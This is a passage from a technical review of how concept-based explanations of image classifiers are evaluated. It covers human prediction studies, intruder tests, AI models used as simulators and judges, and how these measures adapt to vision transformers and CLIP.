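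On the leaves, CRAFT leads SmoothGrad by 1.1 points. With about 30 people per group making 21 predictions each, chance alone makes this difference uncertain by nearly 4 points either way, and differences in skill between participants add to the uncertainty. CRAFT helped on this task compared with no explanation, but there is no good reason to call it better than the best heatmaps.

Fel and colleagues describe CRAFT's improvement on these two tasks as significant, though the published utility scores have no margins of error. The baseline figures come from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to CRAFT or to no explanation. The entry requirements for Mechanical Turk workers also differed slightly between the studies. Colin and colleagues consider it an advantage that new methods can reuse old results, and it does save money, but a difference between the two pools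 of workers would look like an effect of the explanation. Such a difference is unlikely to account for the 33-point gap on the husky task, but it matters more for the smaller gaps.

### The two foxes

On the foxes, no method beat the baseline, in which participants saw no explanation. Saliency matched it. Participants who saw CRAFT's concepts scored 7.8 points lower, but with only 22 people in that group, the gap may be partly chance. ACE's gap of 12.9 points, with 31 people, looks more like real harm. An explanation could do harm by drawing attention to something that doesn't help people predict the model's output, such as fur that looks much the same in both species.

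Colin and colleagues investigated why heatmaps fail on this task. They measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes look, using a score meant to imitate human judgement, and found that heatmaps were less useful when those parts looked more alike. They suggested that heatmaps fail here because they do not show which feature of the highlighted part matters, such as the width of a fox's ears.

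The CRAFT paper presented concepts as the answer to this problem, so the method's score of 0.87 is disappointing. One possible reason is that CRAFT shows a concept as a set of image crops without a name, so a viewer who sees crops of ears must still guess which property of the ears matters. Another is that the model's mistakes may follow no rule that a person can learn from 15 images, in which case no explanation would help. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

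### What three two-class tasks can show

The husky result shows that people with no training in machine learning can learn something true about a model from a concept-based explanation in a few minutes. This matters because faithfulness scores alone can't establish it.

Three tasks are too few to show how often concepts help. Concepts helped greatly on one task, moderately on another and failed to help on the third. More participants would make the husky result more precise, but they wouldn't add tasks. The large success also came on the easiest kind of rule, because a participant who realises that the background determines the model's predictions can anticipate almost all of them.

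Having only two classes also makes the tasks easier, because a participant who understands one concept can often predict both classes from its presence or absence. Colin and colleagues chose two classes to avoid overburdening participants, and they correctly point out that any larger problem can be turned into a choice between one class and all the others. But in ImageNet the others number 999, and the concepts that separate a wolf from a husky may not help separate a wolf from a coyote.

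Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. At that price, researchers could run many more tasks, with several classes and models that aren't deliberately biased. Recruiting and screening people still takes time, which is one reason some researchers now use AI models as judges instead.

### Two4Two

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested concepts on generated images and got a much worse result. Their dataset, Two4Two, shows abstract animals made of eight blocks. The two classes, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in one pair of legs, which is closer to the middle of the body in Peekies. The classes overlap at intermediate leg positions, so leg position alone doesn't always identify the class.

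The program controls every other property of the picture, and the researchers biased two of them. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, which helped the model tell them apart. Obvious Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks and obvious Peekies more cube-like ones, but block shape gave no extra information in ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

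A network may not use a bias built into the images. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested their trained model, which was right on 96.7% of test images, by changing one property of the images at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9%, bending of the body 3.6% and background 2.6%. Shape and bending reversed similar numbers of predictions, but changing the shape moved the model's score in a fairly consistent direction, while bending moved it up or down at random. The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and bending and background as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker for shape than for legs.

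Participants rated each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the model, so guessing would give 50%. They had one of three aids:

- **An image grid** as the baseline, with 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" for one class through "unsure" to "very certain" for the other.
- **Counterfactuals**, which are versions of an image altered step by step until the model changes its mind.
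- **Concepts** from an adapted version of ICE. Each row had five example images with the region of one concept highlighted.

The researchers first tested the grid on 50 people to check that it left room for improvement. Of the valid participants, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did. In an earlier pilot in *Two4Two* (2021), with 30 people and a different pair of biases, 43% found one bias and 47% found the other.

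The main experiment had 240 participants. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their prediction that concepts would do worse than the grid. They excluded 48 people whose written answers suggested careless work or a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the rest.

| Property | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
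| Leg position | relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Concepts did far worse than the grid, and the difference was highly significant. (The paper's text gives the overall accuracy for concepts as 31.7% instead of 32.2%.) The counterfactuals' small lead over the grid was not significant, although they helped people find the colour bias.

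The concept group's accuracy is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the explanations misled people. About 81% of the group thought the background mattered, and 68% thought colour did not. The written answers suggest this happened because many participants expected a relevant property to stand out completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Participants could not tell from this whether the animal's colour, shape or legs were responsible.

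### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the answer is that the two tasks involve different kinds of features. On the husky task, the important feature is the background, which occupies a separate part of the image, so a crop of snow shows it without the animal. In Two4Two, colour, shape and legs share the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues chose them for this reason, and argue that real images often have the same problem, as with race and gender in photographs of faces.

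The concepts were also probably worse. The model in Two4Two has negative activations, so the researchers could not use NMF, which usually gives ICE its part-like concepts. They also took the concepts from a layer about halfway to the classifier, where the spatial resolution was still high enough for highlighting. They kept the five concepts most closely related to the class score, but even these had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with it. The study therefore arguably tested a weak explanation, though someone who applies a published method to a new network may well get a weak explanation too, without noticing.

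The comparison groups differed too. In the CRAFT study, participants who received explanations also saw the images and predictions shown to the baseline group. In Two4Two, the explanation replaced the baseline group's grid, and the images in each row shared a concept instead of a similar prediction. Participants with concepts therefore lacked the most helpful information that the baseline group had. This is a fair test of whether to show people concepts or sorted predictions, but it does not establish that concepts would be useless alongside such a grid, because no participant saw both.

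The CRAFT study, by contrast, used a weak baseline, in which participants saw five images per round with no indication of how sure the model was. Participants might also have noticed the snow in a grid of fifty images sorted by the model's certainty. Comparing CRAFT with such a grid on the husky task would help settle the disagreement, especially if researchers without a method of their own ran the comparison, since Fel is a leading author of both the protocol and CRAFT.

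Finally, the tasks differed. Participants can predict a model's output using any rule that works, but to rate properties they must know which ones the model relies on. A person might correctly predict "wolf" because the picture looks wintry, without realising that snow is the cause. The Two4Two rating task is therefore closer to what a developer needs for finding a bias.

### Coherence and the intruder test

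Many experiments with people measure whether a concept is coherent, meaning that the images that represent it seem to belong together. Coherence is easier to measure than usefulness. In an intruder test, participants see five image crops, four from one concept and one from another, and pick the odd one out. Participants who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

Fel and colleagues used this test to check whether splitting CRAFT's concepts into sub-concepts makes them clearer. Each of the 73 participants looked for 15 intruders among concepts and 15 among sub-concepts. Machine learning experts found 70.2% of the intruders among concepts and 74.8% among sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.18). Lay participants found 61.1% and 67.0% (p = 0.043). All four figures are far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the concepts are clearly coherent, but the benefit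 of splitting them is modest.

In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group of images it fitted better. In both groups of participants, about three quarters of the choices favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than the proportion suggests, because a sub-concept is a smaller, more uniform set of images chosen for their similarity, so a crop from it will usually seem to fit better there.

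A coherent concept is not necessarily useful, because the test of coherence does not involve the model's decision. People can easily pick out one crop of fur among four of grass, even if the model ignores grass. In CRAFT's own sanity check, which used a network with random weights, the concepts mostly grouped crops by colour. People could probably spot a green crop among red ones just as easily, although such a network has learned nothing.

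Participants can also find the intruder for the wrong reason. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a 72-person study that combined an intruder test with choosing another image for a concept and naming a concept. In one example, the intruder was the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant could pick it for either reason and still misunderstand what the other four images had in common, so the naming task is a useful addition.

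Other recent studies also test whether people understand the concepts. In *FaCT* (2025), participants rated 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they seemed. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people a test image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five candidate concepts from the same class matched it. Participants could choose up to three candidates or none. Someone who picks three of the five at random includes the right one 60% of the time, so accuracy means little unless we know how many candidates people chose. The participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were.

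*When more precision is worse* (2026) examines whether people notice a bad explanation, which coherence and utility scores don't measure. In a laboratory study with railway scenes, participants saw a classified image, the AI's decision and five images meant to represent the concept behind it. Sometimes these five images were unsuitable, for example because they all matched the original in a feature such as how far people stood from the tracks, or because they varied in it. This matters in practice because people who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one may trust both.

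These studies help researchers choose between ways of presenting concepts, but participants don't predict the model's output on new images in any of the tasks described here. The studies therefore don't resolve the conflict between CRAFT and Two4Two.

### Do faithful explanations help more?

Colin and colleagues found no clear relation between how faithful their six heatmap methods were and how useful they were to people on the three tasks. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test, which removes pixels. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful. The least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks were among the best on the deletion test. These results do not support using faithfulness scores as a substitute for experiments with people.

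The methods' usefulness rankings also changed with the task, so no single faithfulness ranking could match them all. Saliency was the worst of the six methods on the husky task but among the best two on the leaf task. The researchers suggest that its grainy heatmaps suit fine details such as veins but obscure broad features such as the background.

This is good evidence against choosing a heatmap by its deletion score. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself does not matter, because removing pixels creates unrealistic images, so the deletion score may measure faithfulness badly. The six methods' heatmaps also differ in sharpness and complexity, which could hide an effect of faithfulness.

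Participants in that study saw only heatmaps, so the result doesn't cover concepts. A comparable analysis for concepts would need several methods with both kinds of score on the same tasks. The CRAFT study provides one hint. CRAFT's Sobol indices did better on deletion and insertion tests than the TCAV scores that ACE uses, and CRAFT was also more useful than ACE on all three tasks. But the two methods find different concepts and present them differently, so the better importance scores may explain little of the difference in usefulness.

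*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang et al., 2026) avoided these confounds by changing only the correctness of the explanation. Its 200 participants saw curves instead of images. A simulated AI assigned each curve to class A or B depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The explanation highlighted this stretch, which was hard to find because there were similar random peaks and valleys elsewhere. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the correct stretch.

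Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Unlike in Colin and colleagues' experiment, they could see the highlighting during the test. The highlighting could not reveal the answer because it marked a position that was equally likely for both classes, so participants still had to look at the curve.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
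|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Incorrect explanations clearly reduced participants' accuracy once correctness fell to 70%, where participants did little better than guessing. Lowering correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because accuracy was already close to chance. The effect of lowering correctness from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

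Accuracy varied widely between participants. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, some did very well while others stayed close to guessing. Fewer people did well when the highlighting was less correct, and at 70% and 55% correctness nobody exceeded 75% accuracy. Some participants also predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern, which supports the suspicion that prediction tasks and tasks like the one in Two4Two measure different abilities. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing their performance.

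The experiment shows that a large loss of correctness harms people's predictions, at least when they have no other information. This makes it harder to read Colin and colleagues' result as proof that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. People may not notice smaller differences, though, and the differences between published methods may be that small.

How this applies to concepts is uncertain. Shifted highlighting resembles a concept that points to the wrong part of an image, but has little in common with one whose weight is wrong. HU-MCD's SURF probability error on Caltech-101 was slightly lower than MCD's, but no experiment has tested whether people predict the network's output better with HU-MCD than with MCD.

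## Usefulness scored by AI models instead of people

Experiments with people take time, so researchers increasingly use AI models in place of participants. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations written by AI models. Those in industry almost always use automated judges for generated text because they can seldom wait for human ratings. But interviewees found the scores hard to interpret and verify.

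An AI model can replace people in two ways. In automated simulatability, it acts as the participant, which is shown explanations and then predicts the classifier's output for new inputs. It can also act as a judge that rates how good an explanation looks. Researchers can check the predictions against the classifier's actual output, but they can only compare the ratings with those people give.

### Predicting a classifier's output

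Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, adapted the human prediction experiment to AI models. The simulator $\Psi$ first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then studies examples with the classifier's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the output for $n$ new examples without seeing any explanations. Its score is the share of examples on which it matches the classifier $f$:

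$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\Psi(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

The classifiers in ConSim sort texts rather than images, for example assigning biographies to occupations or tweets to emotions. This makes a concept easy to present, because the five words that activate it most strongly can represent it. The main experiment covered 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and cost about $7, far less than testing a single method with people.

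NMF ranked first, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, another factorisation method. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. NMF also ranked first with two Gemini models. When the simulator had the real class names, explanations made no measurable difference, apparently because it classified the texts itself. Explanations clearly helped when the researchers replaced the names with labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon".

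Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with other models and found problems with both versions. With real class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets before seeing any predictions or explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test examples, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The simulators presumably did this because the same texts misled both them and the classifier. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly.

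To test the version with hidden class names, the researchers added a baseline that uses the class itself as the concept, so the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This baseline beat every method tested, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. The simulator only has to match each number to a name and then classify the text itself. Synonyms would reveal the names too, so some methods may have ranked higher in the original results partly because their concept words resemble the class names. The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters. A stronger one might make better use of explanations, but it would also do the task better without them.

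Applying ConSim to images would require a simulator that can study many images at once, and a way to present visual concepts. Concept names can be wrong, and a simulator shown image crops has to guess what they have in common. The test images would also have to include many of the classifier's mistakes, or a simulator that recognises the animals could ignore the explanations. The husky and fox tasks from the CRAFT study already include many mistakes and come with human results. Running a multimodal simulator on them would show whether it ranks explanations as people do. ConSim acknowledges that there is no proof that simulators do so even for text.

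### CBX-Bench and its human votes

Karadag and colleagues built CBX-Bench to rate the explanations of concept bottleneck models for images. They first had people compare three such models: VLG-CBM, CBM-Suite and LF-CBM, which builds its concept layer from a vision-language model without human labels. They compared each of the three pairs of models on 100 images each from CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365, which made 900 comparisons. Three participants judged each comparison, giving 2,700 votes. Most participants were students.

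Participants saw the image, its true class, each model's prediction and the five concepts that contributed most to it. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. The researchers then combined "equally good" and "equally bad" into a single tie category. All three participants agreed on 283 comparisons (31.4%), two of three agreed on 508 (56.4%), and all three gave different answers on 109 (12.1%).

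The participants evidently shared some standard for a useful explanation, but not a strong one. At least two people agreed on 88% of comparisons, but three people choosing among the four options at random would reach a majority 81% of the time and be unanimous 16% of the time.

### Five AI judges

Karadag and colleagues next had five small open-weight multimodal models rate each explanation from 1 to 9. If judge $j$ gives model $m$'s explanation of image $i$ the score $s_{i,m,j}$, the explanation's quality is

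$$q_{i,m} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_{i,m,j} - 5}{40}$$

Ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, which gives a quality of 28/40, or 0.70. A bottleneck model's score on a dataset is the average over its 100 images. The judges rate each explanation separately because, in direct comparisons, swapping the order of two explanations changed the preferred model 17 to 33% of the time, depending on the judge.

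The table gives the share of human verdicts that the ratings reproduced. "Clear preferences" leaves out human ties.

| Method | Clear preferences | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50.0% | 34.9% |
| Best single judge | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| Majority vote of the five judges | 51.5% | 51.4% |
| Sum of the five scores | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| Sum of the five scores, unanimous human votes only | 83.3% | 75.6% |

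The summed scores clearly beat chance, but their lead over the best single judge disappears once ties are counted. This is probably because a single judge often gives two explanations the same score, which always counts as a miss when people clearly prefer one. A sum of five scores rarely ties, so the panel's advantage may come partly from avoiding ties and not only from better judgement.

These figures also rest on less data than the total of 900 comparisons suggests. The published percentages are consistent with 297 comparisons on 99 images for the clear preferences, so the 70.7% is uncertain by at least 5 points either way. The 83.3% for unanimous votes could rest on as few as 24 comparisons. The researchers also used the same human votes to choose the summed scores as the best of 21 combinations of judging method and rating scale, which probably inflates the result a little.

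### The leaderboard

CBX-Bench also scores two models that were not in the human study. CaBM writes captions for an image and classifies the text, and V2C-CBM uses a tokenizer to turn images into concepts. The table gives each model's quality score, followed by its classification accuracy on the full test set.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709, 76.9% | 0.737, 75.1% | – |
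| VLG-CBM | 0.590, 75.8% | 0.553, 73.2% | 0.582, 41.9% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.491, 86.7% | 0.550, 81.6% | 0.605, 54.6% |
| LF-CBM | 0.486, 74.3% | 0.500, 72.0% | 0.596, 43.7% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309, 83.0% | 0.371, 84.1% | – |

The order is the same on CUB and ImageNet-100 but not on Places365, where VLG-CBM drops from first to last among the original three. That change may be noise, because the three scores on Places365 lie within 0.023 of one another and were published without margins of error. V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on ImageNet-100 but has the lowest score, so the scores measure something other than accuracy.

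The largest gaps separate CaBM and V2C-CBM from the rest, but nobody has checked whether people would agree with the judges about these two. Judges built on language models may rate concepts taken from captions especially highly. CaBM and CBM-Suite also share authors with the benchmark, so it would help if outside researchers repeated the human study with all five models.

### Which ratings depend on the judge

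A single quality score can hide which properties a judge assesses reliably. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked for nine separate ratings. The explanations were written by multimodal models that classified a photograph after seeing a few labelled examples of each class. The study therefore tests judges on concept-based text, not on concepts extracted from a network.

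The researchers gave the judge, a GPT-5 model, the photograph but not the labelled examples. To test whether the missing examples mattered, they had a Qwen model rate 3,504 explanations with and without them. Three researchers also rated 192 explanations by hand, with two of them rating each one. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Qwen with and without examples | GPT-5 and Qwen, both without examples | GPT-5 and people |
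|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Separates the class from the alternatives | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Covers the important features | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Counts features correctly | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Logically coherent | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Free of invented features | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Follows instructions | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
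| Concise | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that leaving out the images affects the ratings for covering important features and for invented features. This makes sense, because a judge can't check a comparison with pictures it wasn't given. But the ratings for conciseness and instruction following changed even more, although neither should depend on the images. The researchers attribute this to explanations written in a formal logic, which are hard to score. Without those explanations, the correlation for conciseness rises only to 0.37, and that for instruction following falls to 0.30. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the judge's inconsistency rather than the missing images.

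The judges differed most clearly on counting, such as whether a flower has as many petals as the explanation states. The GPT-5 and Qwen models hardly agreed on this rating, and people also found it hard to apply. The models also agreed only weakly with people on invented features. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, since most explanations scored near 5. Even so, the study gives little reason to trust an AI judge to catch a concept that isn't in the picture.

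Plausible text can also make judges less strict. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 multimodal models decide whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when given no explanation, but only 29.7% when given a plausible one. The rejection rate of InternVL3.5-8B, which is also on the CBX-Bench panel, fell from 41.7% to 10.4%. One larger proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, became slightly stricter.

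The judges also accepted more correct answers, so the explanations mostly made them more lenient and did not clearly weaken their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A ranking of bottleneck models would not change if the judges were equally lenient towards all of them, but they could favour one model just because its concept names sound more convincing.

### Why a preferred explanation may not be useful

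Suppose two bottleneck models label a photograph "duck". The first model's explanation lists "webbed feet" and "flat bill", but its "webbed feet" concept actually responds to water. The second model's explanation lists "water" and "reeds", which it does rely on. A rater who knows that the bird is a duck will probably prefer the first explanation. Someone who has to predict how each model will label a photograph of a duck on a lawn would learn more from the second.

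The same thing could happen in the husky experiment, where CRAFT helped people by revealing that the model relied on snow. In a preference test, snow looks like a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf. The AI judges in CBX-Bench are told to consider whether the concepts are relevant to the predicted class, so they are likely to take points off an explanation that exposes such a bias.

The instructions include "faithfulness", but define it as whether the weights reflect *plausible* importance. Neither the judges nor the human participants can see what the model computed, so they can't detect leakage, for instance, or the bypass that let Tapli and colleagues train accurate models on meaningless concepts. CBX-Bench also rescales the five displayed contributions to add up to 1, so five concepts that account for a tenth of a class score look the same as five that account for all of it.

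Karadag and colleagues use preferences partly because bottleneck models now use different concept lists, often without human labels, so there is no reference set of correct answers for comparing them. People also find it easier to choose between two explanations than to give each a consistent score. The researchers argue that an explanation's value depends on whether its concepts are visible in the image, relevant to the class and convincing as reasons for the prediction, but they state that a high rank does not prove an explanation faithful.

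This is a reasonable case for using preference to measure how sensible an explanation looks. Readers may ignore an explanation that makes no sense to them, and 100 images chosen by a fixed rule are better evidence than isolated examples chosen by a method's developers. But a low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that it accurately describes a bad model, and a developer would respond to these in opposite ways. "Plausibility" would also be a better name than "usefulness" for what CBX-Bench scores. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses that term for its own evaluation, in which an AI model sorts concepts by whether they are relevant to a prediction.

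### Testing preference and prediction together

A combined test would collect preferences and predictions for the same explanations. One group of people would rate the explanations, as in CBX-Bench. Another group would study them and then, as in the CRAFT study, predict each model's output. The images for this task would include many that the model gets wrong. AI judges and simulators would do both tasks on a larger set, and researchers would compare their results with the people's before relying on them.

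The test would also need controls. One group should see only the images and predictions. Another should see an explanation that only names the predicted class, a control that Poché and colleagues recommend for AI simulators when class names are hidden. For a third control, a language model could list plausible concepts from the image and the predicted class, without access to the classifier. If raters like that list as much as the real explanations, their preferences do not depend on what the classifier computed.

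Neither preferences nor predictions would fully establish that explanations are faithful, so researchers could add a deletion test or a surrogate score, and use Kumar and Ahuja's check with randomised explanations. The comparison should also include more than three bottleneck models, because two unrelated scores would rank three models in the same order one time in six by chance.

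## Which measures still apply to large vision models

Researchers developed most of the methods and measures described so far on convolutional networks with a fixed list of classes. A large vision model is usually a vision transformer and often has no such list. It cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention lets each token take in information from all the others. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole image.

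The table lists what the existing methods and measures require.

| Requirement | What depends on it | Does a large vision model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No negative activations | ICE, CRAFT | No |
| Activation positions that match image regions | concept heatmaps, location tests | Partly |
| A linear step from concepts to output | SURF, MCD's completeness, the theorem on optimal importance estimators | At the last layer only |
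| A fixed list of classes | TCAV, deletion tests, surrogates | Only once someone adds a task |
| Fewer concepts than dimensions | removing one concept without changing others | Not with many classes |
| Concept labels | concept accuracy, purity and leakage scores | Rarely |

### Negative activations

ICE and CRAFT use NMF, so they rely on a step, common in convolutional networks, that sets negative activations to zero. Transformer activations include negative numbers, which NMF cannot reproduce because its concept amounts and directions are never negative. The closest it can get to the activation (3, −2) is (3, 0), however many concepts it uses.

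Kumar and Ahuja therefore left both methods out of their test on a vision transformer, along with MCD, which they call incompatible with transformers. But Elisha and colleagues report results for ICE and MCD on two vision transformers. They presumably changed either the activations or the factorisation in ICE, so their ICE scores are weak evidence about the published method. The newer *FACE* (2025) has the same limitation. It modifies NMF so that the rebuilt activations also preserve the classifier's predictions, but it still assumes non-negative activations.

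Adding a large enough constant to every number removes the negative values, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. For example, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Adding 1 to every number gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0. Adding 10 gives a cosine of 0.98, so the two activations now point in almost the same direction.

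Semi-NMF is a better fix. It keeps the concept amounts non-negative but allows negative numbers in the directions. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and Semi-NMF for vision transformers. The drawback is that Semi-NMF concepts can partly cancel each other, and NMF's concepts probably resemble parts largely because they can't. Zhang and colleagues' finding that people understand NMF concepts better than PCA ones may therefore not apply to Semi-NMF. Deletion tests and surrogates still work, since neither needs non-negative activations.

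### Activation positions and image regions

In a convolutional network, the numbers at the top left of an activation mostly describe the top left of the picture, so researchers can turn them into a heatmap. Attention weakens this link because, after several layers, the token for a patch showing a bird's beak may also contain information about the water around the bird. A heatmap that highlights the beak is then weak evidence that the concept depends on the beak.

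Elisha and colleagues limit ConEx's heatmaps to convolutional networks for this reason. In their deletion and insertion tests on transformers, they replaced importance scores for individual images with TCAV scores. This makes the tests coarser, because a concept's TCAV score is the same for every image of a class. In the toy classifier, the best order for the photograph with beak 2, wing 1 and water 3 is to remove water, then beak, then wing. For a photograph with beak 2, wing 3 and no water, that order gives an area of 18, while the best order gives 6.

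All four methods in that comparison had insertion areas about 31% lower on ViT-B than on ResNet50. Elisha and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of working with patches. The switch to TCAV scores is probably not the main reason, because ACE used them on both networks and its insertion area fell by the same proportion. But the areas also depend on how confident each network is, so the gap doesn't prove that concepts explain transformers less well.

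ConEx builds concept vectors for transformers by averaging the tokens of patches that overlap the concept. It takes these tokens from the sixth layer, where they retain much of their positional information. The drawback is that many non-linear steps lie between that layer and the output.

Another repair is to locate the concepts with a different model. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) proposes LAD, in which a language model lists 25 concepts for each class. LAD typically makes 49 copies of an image, each with a red circle in a different place, and CLIP rates how well every concept fits every copy. LAD uses these ratings as the concept amounts and fits only the directions to the classifier's activations.

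On a ResNet34, the rebuilt activations preserved essentially all of the network's predictions, and the deletion score was 0.902 (higher is better). The main experiments used only convolutional networks, so they don't show how well this repair works on transformers.

In a control on the ResNet34, Akash and colleagues let the factorisation learn the concept amounts instead of taking them from CLIP. The rebuilt activations preserved the predictions just as well, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Checking whether rebuilt activations preserve a model's predictions is therefore too easy a test to use alone.

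### The step from concepts to output

A transformer with a linear classifier on top computes its class scores as weighted sums of the last activation, so SURF and the completeness measure from MCD still work at that layer. Earlier layers need the same workarounds as in a convolutional network.

CLIP can also classify without a trained classifier, by comparing the image's embedding $z$ with the embedding $t_k$ of a text such as "a photo of a heron". The score of class $k$ is proportional to the cosine between them:

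$$\cos(z, t_k) = \frac{z \cdot t_k}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

The numerator of the cosine is a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, but dividing by the length of $z$ can distort a deletion test. Suppose $z$ is (3, 4) and the text embedding is (1, 0), so the cosine, which serves as the class score, is 0.6. The second entry of $z$ adds nothing to the numerator, so its concept seems irrelevant. But setting that entry to zero shortens $z$ from 5 to 3, which raises the class score to 1.

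Dividing by the embedding's original length throughout the test makes the score linear again without changing the ranking of classes for the unaltered image. But the test then uses a slightly different computation from the one CLIP performs on the altered embedding, so reporting both versions would make sense.

### What "the output" means without a class list

DINOv2 turns an image into an embedding but does not predict whether the image shows, for example, a heron. Most faithfulness measures need such a prediction to compare with, so a researcher has to supply one.

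Researchers most commonly add a classifier by training a linear layer on the embeddings of a labelled dataset, and they explain the layer's class scores. All the last-layer measures then apply, but the explanation covers only the classes in that dataset.

CLIP can produce an output without further training by measuring an image's **similarity to a list of texts**. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* treats CLIP used this way as an encoder followed by a classifier. The choice of texts affects the explanation. For a picture of a husky in snow, the snow may decide the result if the options are "husky" and "wolf", but almost any animal-related concept is enough for CLIP to choose "husky" if the other option is "teapot". A faithfulness score for CLIP should therefore always come with the list of texts.

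Shi and colleagues' MM-CBM can compute concept values for any text, not only the class names it was trained on, so users can add classes by typing their names. The table compares its accuracy with that of the CLIP model it builds on, first without training on the target dataset and then with added layers trained on that dataset.

| Dataset | CLIP, no training | MM-CBM, no training | CLIP, trained layer | MM-CBM, trained layers |
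|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 66.1% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| CUB | 62.3% | 36.3% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

The version without training can add classes freely, but it scores 26 points lower on CUB. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts may lack the attributes that distinguish bird species. This version also drops the limit of five concepts per class score, so its predictions may depend on far more concepts than a person could read.

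Researchers can also use the embedding as the output and measure how well it can be reconstructed from the concepts. This requires no classes, but it treats every part of the embedding as equally relevant, even parts that no later task uses.

Some measures avoid the problem by not testing faithfulness. *FaCT* introduces a score for how consistent a concept is across images, computed from DINOv2's features without using classes. It takes little compute, but if the model under study is DINOv2, the score evaluates the model's concepts using the model's own features.

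### Five thousand directions in one space

Methods such as ICE and CRAFT find a separate set of concepts for each class. Kumar and Ahuja used five concepts for each of 101 classes, which gave 505 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 5,000 directions. At most 2,048 of these can be independent, so at least 2,952 must be combinations of the others. ViT-B has only 768 dimensions, so the share of redundant directions would be higher.

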